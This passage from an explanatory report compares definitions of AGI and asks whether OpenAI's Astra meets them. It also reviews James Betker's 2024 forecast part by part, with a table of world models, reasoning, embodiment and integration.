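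Marcus cited these tasks in reply to Huang and, according to the unsigned news digest *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release*, credits Astra with only one or two of them. His count looks strict given ARC-AGI-3 and the recent formal proofs, but ARC-AGI-3's abstract puzzles are simpler than most commercial video games, and Claude, not Astra, formalised Fermat's theorem.

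Hardly anyone could do eight of the ten tasks on the list, and most people would struggle with the book, the discovery and the program. Failing the test therefore wouldn't show that a system lacked general intelligence, which is a drawback if the list is used as a definition. It works better as Marcus and Brundage use it, where passing is sufficient evidence of general intelligence.

The definition from the consultancy Forrester falls between these extremes. Forrester published it 13 months before announcing, in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, that Astra met it. The charter's threshold is higher. According to Epoch's evidence, even models newer than Astra fall short of an employee's standard on Epoch's own research tasks, which makes it hard to argue that they outperform people at most paid work.

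Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI. There was less reason to argue about definitions when systems were weak, because a chatbot from 2015 met none of the definitions in this section. Progress since then has been uneven. The same model can excel at research mathematics but complete less than half of a set of office workflows, so it meets some definitions and not others. The choice of definition now affects whether a real product counts as AGI. If progress continues, the disagreement should shrink again once a system meets even the strictest definitions.

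### Betker's forecast, two and a half years later

In *General Intelligence (2024)*, Betker estimated separately how long each part would take. He thought researchers could work on slow reasoning and embodiment at the same time, so he took the longer of those two estimates, added one or two years for integration, and got a total of three to five years.

| Part | Forecast in June 2024 | Situation in December 2026 |
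|---|---|---|
| World models | Basically solved | Strong in unfamiliar puzzle games, less reliable in physical settings |
| Slow reasoning | 2–3 years | First reasoning model after three months |
| Embodiment | 1–2 years | Robots manage about half of practised chores in unfamiliar homes |
| Integration | A further 1–2 years | Working in agents that use computers, at an early stage in robots |
| AGI | 3–5 years | Due between June 2027 and June 2029 |

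He was most clearly wrong about slow reasoning, where he was too cautious. He may have been forecasting reasoning good enough for his whole cycle, which OpenAI's o1 may not have been. Even so, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came 29 months after his post, well inside the range he gave.

Betker's confidence about world models looks premature. Almost two years later, the leading models scored less than 1% on ARC-AGI-3. The standard setup understates their capabilities, but Astra scored 62.7% in the same setup, so the earlier models still lacked something important. Betker expected scale to make world models more robust, and OpenAI says Astra came from its largest training run. But OpenAI also changed its training methods, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from scale.

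Work on embodiment has produced the "really impressive progress" he expected within two years, but no robot is yet ready for the rest of his cycle.

Betker's overall forecast is still open, and the outcome depends on the first part of his definition, interaction with an environment. If any responsive environment counts, Astra operating a computer arguably meets all three parts, and AGI arrived a little earlier than he predicted. But Betker had an embodied agent in mind, and his forecast for that runs until 2029. He allowed "a few more years" after that to convince people like Gary Marcus.
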